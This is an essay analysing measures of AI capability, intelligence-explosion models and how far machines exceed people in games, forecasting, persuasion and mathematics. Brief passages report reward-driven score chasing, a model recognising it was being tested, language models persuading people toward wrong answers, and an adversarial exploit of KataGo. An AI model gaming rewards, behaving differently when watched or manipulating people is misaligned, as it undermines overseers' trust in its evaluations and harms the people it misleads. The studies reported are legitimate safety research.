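This became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed using perplexity to decide how far AI development should go. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the methods used in modern AI use the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI called perplexity its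 "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be.

Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it leaves models room to improve after most tests no longer do, and because developers can measure it before the later stages of training. But it is an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did, so AI passed people on this scale long before it could do most of their work.

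OpenAI also published the log-perplexity (the same thing as loss) of its own models on text from its codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length, neither of which the measure captures. He also reported Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though he doubted it.

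According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that more transformative abilities should follow between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. If he is right, the curve is much better for forecasting the next model's loss than for forecasting its abilities.

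### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. He also published Anthropic's figures, many of which appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

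| Model | Loss on the developer's own test text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test text, so a reader can compare losses only within each company.

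Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

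He also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could make it look worse by changing how training ends or by using a slightly different training objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour compared four models given the same later training. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' abilities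 and of how much AI speeds up AI research.

The exchange also produced some of the best evidence so far that better software can make models more capable without more training compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. If he is right, either Mythos 5 is an exception or the forum post's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for it is far too high. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a lot of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

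### When many weak researchers are not enough

Most growth models of self-improvement treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Under it, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

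His model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computation yields on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the amount of computation stay fixed. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for neglecting another.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and its AI can do half of the tasks. Even if the AI becomes infinitely efficient, people still have to do the other half. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well tasks substitute for one another, total output cannot exceed that of about 5,900 human researchers. If the AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 366,000, because all 1,000 people can concentrate on the remaining tenth.

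Greater capability without greater efficiency also fails, in this case because computation is limited. If the company's chips supply only as much work as another 1,000 researchers, total output cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers. This is true even if AI can do every task, because automating more tasks only divides the same computation among them.

Self-improvement therefore has to meet two conditions to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI research labour must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates how many times each one doubles:

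| | Doublings per doubling of research effort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (supply of AI labour) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability (ceiling set by human-only tasks) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The efficiency figure comes from published estimates of algorithmic progress. He measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. He assumed that each time a given task length doubles, the share of tasks longer than it falls by a constant proportion, so each doubling of the horizon removes the same proportion of the tasks still left to people.

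Both central estimates are above 1, but the efficiency estimate is only slightly above it. In simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Self-improvement kept accelerating in 85% of the draws in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

The 49% depends heavily on the model's structure. The model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, which would make acceleration harder, and it sets no upper limit on efficiency. Under Forethought's rule for approaching a ceiling, a return of 1.07 would fall below 1 after about 7% of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. If twelve orders of magnitude remained, acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

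The model is more useful for assessing Greenblatt's conversion. It implies that a thousandfold increase in copies helps research a great deal if the copies can do nearly all the tasks involved, and much less if they can do only half. Most of the benefit of efficiency may therefore come late, after the copies have become capable enough to remove the human bottlenecks.

### Progress on different scales

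Ord sees a related gap in models that assume AI already matches human researchers and then track its efficiency. He says they describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards them as a kind of lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Unlimited efficiency would not by itself make a program general. With it, Stockfish would play perfect chess but could not write a letter. A system that can write programs could do more, because with unlimited computation it could run Levin search and solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. But many research decisions, such as which problem is worth ten years of work, have no quick check.

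Researchers prefer to model efficiency partly because it is easier to measure than capability. They can measure how much more efficient a new method is as long as they can tell when two systems are equally capable. But they need a scale to say that one system is twice as capable as another, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the progress curve.

Suppose a system gets 8% of a fixed set of tasks wrong, and its error rate halves every year. Its success rate rises from 92% to 96%, 98% and 99%, so progress seems to be slowing. But the average number of tasks per error grows exponentially, from 12.5 to 25, 50 and 100, and the number of halvings rises by one a year. If the error rate instead falls by two percentage points a year, the success rate rises in a straight line to 100% after four years, when the number of tasks per error becomes infinite. All of these scales rank each year's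 version of the system in the same order.

One of Ord's equations shows the same effect with very fast growth. A quantity A whose rate of growth is A × log(A) rises faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. If it starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. In orders of magnitude, A goes from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which is ordinary exponential growth.

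A prediction that intelligence will grow exponentially, or become infinite, therefore means little until its author says what the scale measures. A score that rises from 179 to 186 shows that a model has improved, but not how much more research it can do. Time horizons have a more familiar unit, hours of human work, but a system that completed half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon and still fail at the other half.

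## What human evolution and differences between people suggest

Evolution raised general ability from the level of an ape to that of a person, and biologists know roughly how much extra hardware that took. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. The difference in neurons may be smaller, since Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives people 86 billion and the other great apes 20 to 40 billion. Yet the difference in ability is large enough that people have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites.

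Yudkowsky made this comparison central to his 2013 case for an intelligence explosion. He used it against the claim that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power, since the step from ape to human took only a fourfold increase. He also thinks the extra size explains little of the difference between apes and humans. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough, people would have appeared much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. If he is right, better software on similar hardware can change what a mind can do as well as how fast it does it.

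He sees no sign that the improvements became harder to find along the way. If carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average, the mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, spreading takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, it takes over two million years, and the mutation dies out 99.94% of the time. If improvements to the brain had come to give so small an advantage, hardly any would have spread in the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*.

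This reasoning limits how far the advantage in offspring could have fallen, which is different from the advantage in thinking. If people competed to marry the cleverest partner, a slightly better brain might have brought many more children. Selection may also have shifted from other organs to the brain, putting the brain under far more selection pressure than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky accepts both possibilities. Such a shift would mean that returns held steady while the selection pressure grew.

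The time intelligence took to evolve may also understate how hard it was to evolve, because only a species that succeeded can look back at it. If many lockpickers have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred, the few who finish will have spent about as long on the easier locks as on the harder ones. Yudkowsky thinks there may be such an improbable step somewhere in the history of life, but that the few million years between apes and people are too short to contain one.

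### Why brains grew

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19% instead of 20%. If more thinking were of little use, brains would evolve to be smaller and use less energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more useful, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Larger brains would then have made the next improvement in algorithms more useful.

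He admits that this gives no figure for the returns. Human brains also stopped getting larger at some point, perhaps because a larger head would not fit through the birth canal. But some people have much larger heads than average, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Either more neurons had stopped adding much ability, or more ability had stopped leading to more children.

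A recent model explains the growth in brain size differently. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates females who use skills to get energy and divide it among the brain, the ovaries and the rest of the body. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species, from an australopithecine to modern humans. In the model, selection acts directly only on fertility, through the number of mature ovarian follicles. Larger brains evolve because development links them to high fertility later in life. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes human brain size as a possible by-product.

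The model is simplified, with females that reproduce by cloning and face the same risk of death at every age. If it is right, the growth of the brain is weaker evidence that evolution selected for intelligence. But human-sized brains evolve in the model only if the environment is difficult and learning remains worthwhile as skill increases. González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture could have kept learning worthwhile by giving skilled individuals more to learn, in which case the benefits of learning would have come partly from what other people knew.

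### What culture explains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks culture explains most of the gap. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich*, he points to European explorers who starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had human brains and every reason to find food, but they could not work out in months what the local people had learned over many generations. Bitter cassava, for example, contains cyanide, and people in South America developed a long process for removing it. When the plant reached Africa without that process, people prepared it badly and slowly poisoned themselves.

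In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that evolution added 56 billion neurons in two million years mainly for learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving problems individually. A count of the steps needed to make stone tools gives this some support (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). Tools took 1 to 6 steps before 1.8 million years ago, and 4 to 7 from then until about 600,000 years ago. After that they took 5 to 18, as one would expect once each generation was building on the last.

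But brains were growing during the same period, so the dates cannot separate the two causes. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes a loop going back at least 3.3 million years, in which tools changed which bodies natural selection favored and the changed bodies made new tools possible.

Experiments on living apes separate them a little better. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the two groups did about equally well on problems involving physical objects, but the children did much better on social ones. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes further and calls the difference in individual intelligence "small to none".

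That conclusion goes too far. The chimpanzees in the tests were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead, and no one has taught a chimpanzee algebra. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. When Patel objected that no amount of shared learning would get ants to the Moon, Henrich replied that most human societies never got there either. But he agreed that chimpanzees could not have arrived at the scientific method through culture without genetic change.

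### One machine or many

If Henrich is right, a very able machine that started with no knowledge would do about as badly as the explorers. A machine trained on human text starts with much of human culture, so its difficulties would begin when it tried to add to that culture. *Limits to Learning* argues that no single mind can collect enough experience to get far ahead of the society around it. AlphaGo Zero took only days to surpass what people had learned about Go over centuries because it could generate its own games, but few subjects let a machine generate its own experience in this way. When Patel suggested that Henrich's work makes a single all-powerful superintelligence less likely, Henrich agreed.

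His account is more favourable to many machines working together. Henrich and Muthukrishna list a population's size, connections and diversity as the main sources of new ideas. Patel pointed out that AI systems could directly copy what they know and grow in number without limit. Henrich saw great potential in this, but worried that such a population would be too uniform, since many human inventions began as copying mistakes or chance meetings.

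Too much contact can also slow progress, because everyone adopts the first decent solution. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and they largely disappeared from American roads for a century. A thousand copies of one model that share every result immediately would be especially prone to settling on the first decent solution. Their developers could train them differently or keep some groups apart, but both would use up computation.

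The largest gain from sharing may also be in the past. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, going from no shared knowledge to a little multiplies what a population can do far more than going from a little to nearly all. A hundred million people who share 1% of their work pool as much as a million who share everything, so a thousand perfectly connected machines of equal ability would still pool far less. Yudkowsky doubts that people have already made most of this gain. The printing press only improved an existing way of sharing knowledge, yet it seems to have had larger effects than writing did.

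### The least able species that could build a civilisation

If accumulated culture was much of what made civilisation possible, a species needed only enough ability to keep its knowledge growing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Ability rose slowly over millions of years, while farming, writing and industry all appeared within about 12,000 years. The first species to reach the minimum ability would therefore have built a civilisation before evolution had time to raise its ability much more.

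The dates fit this only roughly. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time nobody farmed. People in several parts of the world then began farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate had limited them more than intelligence had. They may have been above the minimum for a long time. Still, 300,000 years is less than a tenth of the four million over which brains tripled in size, so evolution probably had not raised their intelligence far above the minimum.

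A species that only just qualifies as a general intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one, just as the first working version of a program is unlikely to be the best version. Intelligence above the human level is therefore probably possible, but this doesn't show how far above. Brains made of neurons may not have much room to improve. According to Scientific American, doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%, and fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres fire at random too often to be useful. Computers don't have nerve fibres, but they have other wiring problems.

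*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that machines could meet bottlenecks and that greater intelligence does not always bring greater power. It adds that those bottlenecks need not be near the human level. This seems right, but they could still be only a little above it.

### How much people differ

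People differ far more in what they achieve than in the size of their brains. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, and Henrich at 0.24, so size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in IQ. John von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person, without having a brain twice the normal size. Small differences in wiring, chemistry or experience must therefore be able to make a large difference to what people achieve.

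Scores on ability tests predict achievement, though loosely. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. The relationship seems to persist among the highest scorers. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed people who had scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at about age 13. Decades later, the top quarter of that group had earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter.

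Henrich accepts that genes affect such differences but gives more weight to circumstances. Before Albert Einstein published special relativity, his reading group had discussed many of the ideas it uses, and his job at the patent office included examining devices for synchronising clocks. Henri Poincaré reached the same equations at nearly the same time. Henrich also thinks IQ measures the abilities that modern institutions reward. He says that the average in 1900 would have been about 70 by today's scoring, and that genes cannot have changed enough since then to explain the rise.

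The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that a person with the favourable version of every gene affecting intelligence might have an IQ of over 1,000. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that 10,000 genetic variants each add the same small amount to a person's score, and that everyone has an independent, even chance of inheriting each one. The average person would have 5,000 of them, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, would be 50. Almost everyone alive would have between 4,700 and 5,300. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points, above average.

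By this arithmetic, chance alone would only ever produce a small part of the possible range. The arithmetic holds only if the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Variants that help separately may do nothing together, or cause harm. Breeders have taken chickens well outside their natural range. A 2005 meat breed weighed over four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed on the same feed, but fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure. The variants found so far predict only about a tenth of the variation in test scores, and part of that reflects upbringing, because parents provide their children's home as well as their genes.

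An IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning, because the scale ranks people against one another. Only about one person in a billion would score 190 or higher, which is six standard deviations above average. Hsu's argument makes it plausible that the human design could produce people somewhat more capable than any who have lived, but it doesn't show what someone 100 standard deviations above average could do, or whether such a person could exist.

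### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He compares them to computers that can run any program, which can compute anything that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. He thinks people made a similar jump to universality that chimpanzees never made, and that there is no further jump to make. On this view, a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using computers.

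Yudkowsky answered a similar idea from a novel by Greg Egan. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. If one of them were immortal and never bored, they could simulate von Neumann's brain step by step with a pencil and an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person simulating him still would not. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same work, so a mind can be universal in the computer scientist's sense without having useful ways to represent every idea.

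Deutsch can reply that explaining is a different ability from following instructions, and that people who fail at algebra lack interest or good teaching. No one has tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But the difference in speed matters even if he is right. Someone doing one operation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain.

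Memory sets similar limits. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a problem about whole numbers, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 250,000 years to read it. Deutsch might say that the proof is a long list of cases and explains nothing. But some true explanations may also be long, and their parts may make sense only to a mind that can hold them all at once. Notes and computers can store the parts, but the reader still has to combine them in human working memory.

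Yudkowsky admits that every future technology people can imagine seems to be within their grasp. This is only weak evidence for Deutsch's view, since people would have trouble imagining technologies beyond their grasp. Even if machines can surpass people only in speed and memory, better code still matters because it can provide more of both. An explanation that would take a person 1,000 years to follow is understandable in Deutsch's sense, but only a faster machine could use it.

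## How far above people machines get on particular tasks

On some tasks, machines already use far more speed and memory than any person has, so we can measure how much difference this makes. The result depends partly on whether the task has a highest possible score. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe, where being intelligent means playing well. A perfect strategy is easy to learn, and an agent that has learned it cannot improve, even on a computer a million times as fast. Chess also has a best way of playing, but computing it is not feasible, so programs in a world of chess games could keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it. Hutter thought the universe might hold enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

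As with error rates, the last steps towards perfect play look small or enormous depending on the scale. Hutter prefers a scale on which they look small, because a program just short of perfect plays almost as well as a perfect one. But he says a tiny advantage might still decide which of two competing agents survives, as a split second can decide a race. The real world is far richer than chess, and he doubts that people are close to the upper bound there, though he cannot rule it out.

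### Board games

Checkers is the simplest real case. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues finished a calculation begun 18 years earlier, proving that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives checkers as an example of a problem that leaves no room for better performance once it is solved. He also notes that the limits of intelligence in general may be too far away to matter.

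A perfect checkers player could have done only slightly better than the best human player, the world champion Marion Tinsley. In 1992 Tinsley played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. A perfect player would have avoided the two losses and perhaps won a few more games.

Chess leaves more room to surpass people. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had, while the strongest programs have ratings above 3,600. A player rated 700 below an opponent can expect to score less than 2% of the available points. The comparison is approximate, because programs get these ratings by playing one another.

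Handicap games measure the gap more directly. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 points to 1.5, although he started each game with an advantage such as an extra pawn. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained for handicap games have since beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. A knight is worth about three pawns, and being a knight ahead would normally decide a game between two grandmasters.

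A perfect chess player would probably not be rated far above the best programs. The strongest programs nearly always draw when they play each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer championships use uneven positions to get decisive games. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect player would rarely beat a program that makes so few losing mistakes. In 2011 Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth studied how ratings rise as players' average error falls. Extending the trend to zero error gave perfect play a rating of about 3,600. Programs have since passed that figure on computer rating lists, so either the two scales differ or the estimate was too low.

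Chess ratings can understate how much better one player understands the game than another. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including one where the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. No grandmaster could find that win, but such positions almost never come up, so being able to win them would hardly change a program's rating.

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones to have a fair chance against a perfect player. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program made by Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. If that guess was about right, the best people are only a few stones short of perfect play, yet they lose almost every game played without extra stones against the best programs.

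### How a superhuman program can lose to an amateur

The best Go programs are also some way from perfect. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any person, but it generally played poorly and lost to amateurs.

Its main method was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The researchers later tested three ways of defending KataGo, and new attacks beat all of them.

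KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and neither side in those games had a reason to build such rings. This is a practical example of the weakness Legg described in predictors, which can fail on a simple sequence designed to defeat them. A perfect player would have no such weakness. How much a program can still improve therefore depends on its opponents. KataGo had little left to gain against ordinary opponents, but a great deal against one looking for its weaknesses.

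### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that few tasks leave machines as much room to outperform people as chess does. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams and used simple software. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that people are already close to the minimum. Even an ideal forecaster cannot know how most elections will end, whereas good play in chess depends only on the position.

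A small calculation shows why the gap might stay narrow. Suppose that on all the available evidence a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a forecaster says 60%. Forecasting tournaments often score forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If that score is multiplied by 100, one point is a difference of about 1% in the probability. On average, the forecaster who says 60% scores only about two points lower than an ideal one who says 70%.

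*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes one of the best recent tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its ten best-performing AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Scores below zero mean the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
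| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This implies a standard error of about three points, so the bots could be anywhere from six points worse than the professionals to six points better. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging in more forecasts did not make up for their lower quality.

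AI agents and skilled human forecasters also perform at similar levels on other tests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

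The prediction holds so far, but it is too early to tell whether it will last. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the bots' scores to level off close to zero, about level with the professionals. But a system that will eventually surpass people would also score close to zero at some point, and the bots gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. If the bots are still level with the professionals after several more generations of models, that would be good evidence for a ceiling.

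Stories of AIs making fortunes on prediction markets don't show that machines have a larger lead, because a forecaster only slightly better than other traders can make a fortune by betting often. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, where people bet on future events. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it, so such stories are weak evidence of how common success is. Even if this claim is accurate, the AI could have made that much by winning 55% of its bets at even odds and staking a tenth of its money each time. Leaving aside fees and limits on the size of bets, this would typically take about 2,200 bets, or roughly ten a day.

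### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. One of the closest tests is a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. Its 1,242 participants answered quiz questions for money while either another person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants followed the model's suggestions about 7.6 percentage points more often than a person's.

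The human persuaders could earn bonuses for success, but they were ordinary, untrained participants, so the result does not refute the prediction. A wrong quiz answer also matters little, and someone who accepts a stranger's word about a capital city might still refuse to hand over their savings.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on political questions, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, so ordinary models had not reached the limit. This kind of training helped more than making the models larger. No one has published a comparison between models and highly trained human persuaders over weeks or months of contact, which good salesmen and confidence tricksters often rely on. We therefore still largely don't know how far above people machines could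 get at persuasion.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has no highest score, because every proof leads to new questions, and some of the answers need arguments longer than any person could follow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had recently been resolved. In the six months to the start of December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the previous record rate of four in a year. The 32 included perhaps the most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with internal Claude models.

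Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI gained its lead just by searching for counterexamples, which can be much easier than finding a general proof.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech and his co-authors estimate very roughly that a typical result took between $100 and $1,000 of computation. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

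The model made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten at that budget. Not all of its successes show that it can do things people cannot. Many open problems have had only a few specialists working on them, and a system that can cheaply try thousands will solve some that a capable person could have solved with a year to spend on them. That explanation is weaker for the most-discussed problems, which generations of mathematicians had tried to solve.

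Some of the strongest results came from combining known ideas. Before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, an OpenAI model had already proved a weaker version, which ruled out a quarter of the region where exceptions remained possible. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 199-page paper proves one new tool but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Mathematicians already knew both methods, so they could apparently have found the missing step with existing knowledge, but no one had.

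Counting solved problems does not measure how much more mathematics people now understand. In August, before most of these results, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called such counts a crude measure and AI's contributions hard to value, although submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year. In software security, for example, lists of known flaws were growing much faster than lists of flaws that attackers had used, so many of the extra discoveries may have mattered little. djbinder avoids some of this difficulty by ranking problems according to how often papers mention them, because a minor problem is unlikely to reach the top 100.

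### Choosing experiments

Checking an answer takes more work in most sciences than in mathematics, so researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight problems in AI research, including choosing training text and training a language model. A model or a human expert proposed each experiment and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

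Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They tested 20 AI models six times on each problem. If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

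Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Final scores doubled much more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both figures can be right because progress slows down within an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to get the rest. A model that scores about 5% higher than the expert at every point would match that final score in half the time, so a fairly small difference in quality would give it a multiplier of 2.

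The test may favour the models in another way, since every problem came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not worked without the scoring method, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. The best experts were also more careful about chance than the model Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that.

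None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. About 72% of the human solutions combined published techniques, 20% only tuned a known method, and 8% changed a technique in some important way. The experiment therefore does not show that people are more inventive, only that recombining known ideas was the best anyone managed in 40 hours of chip time.

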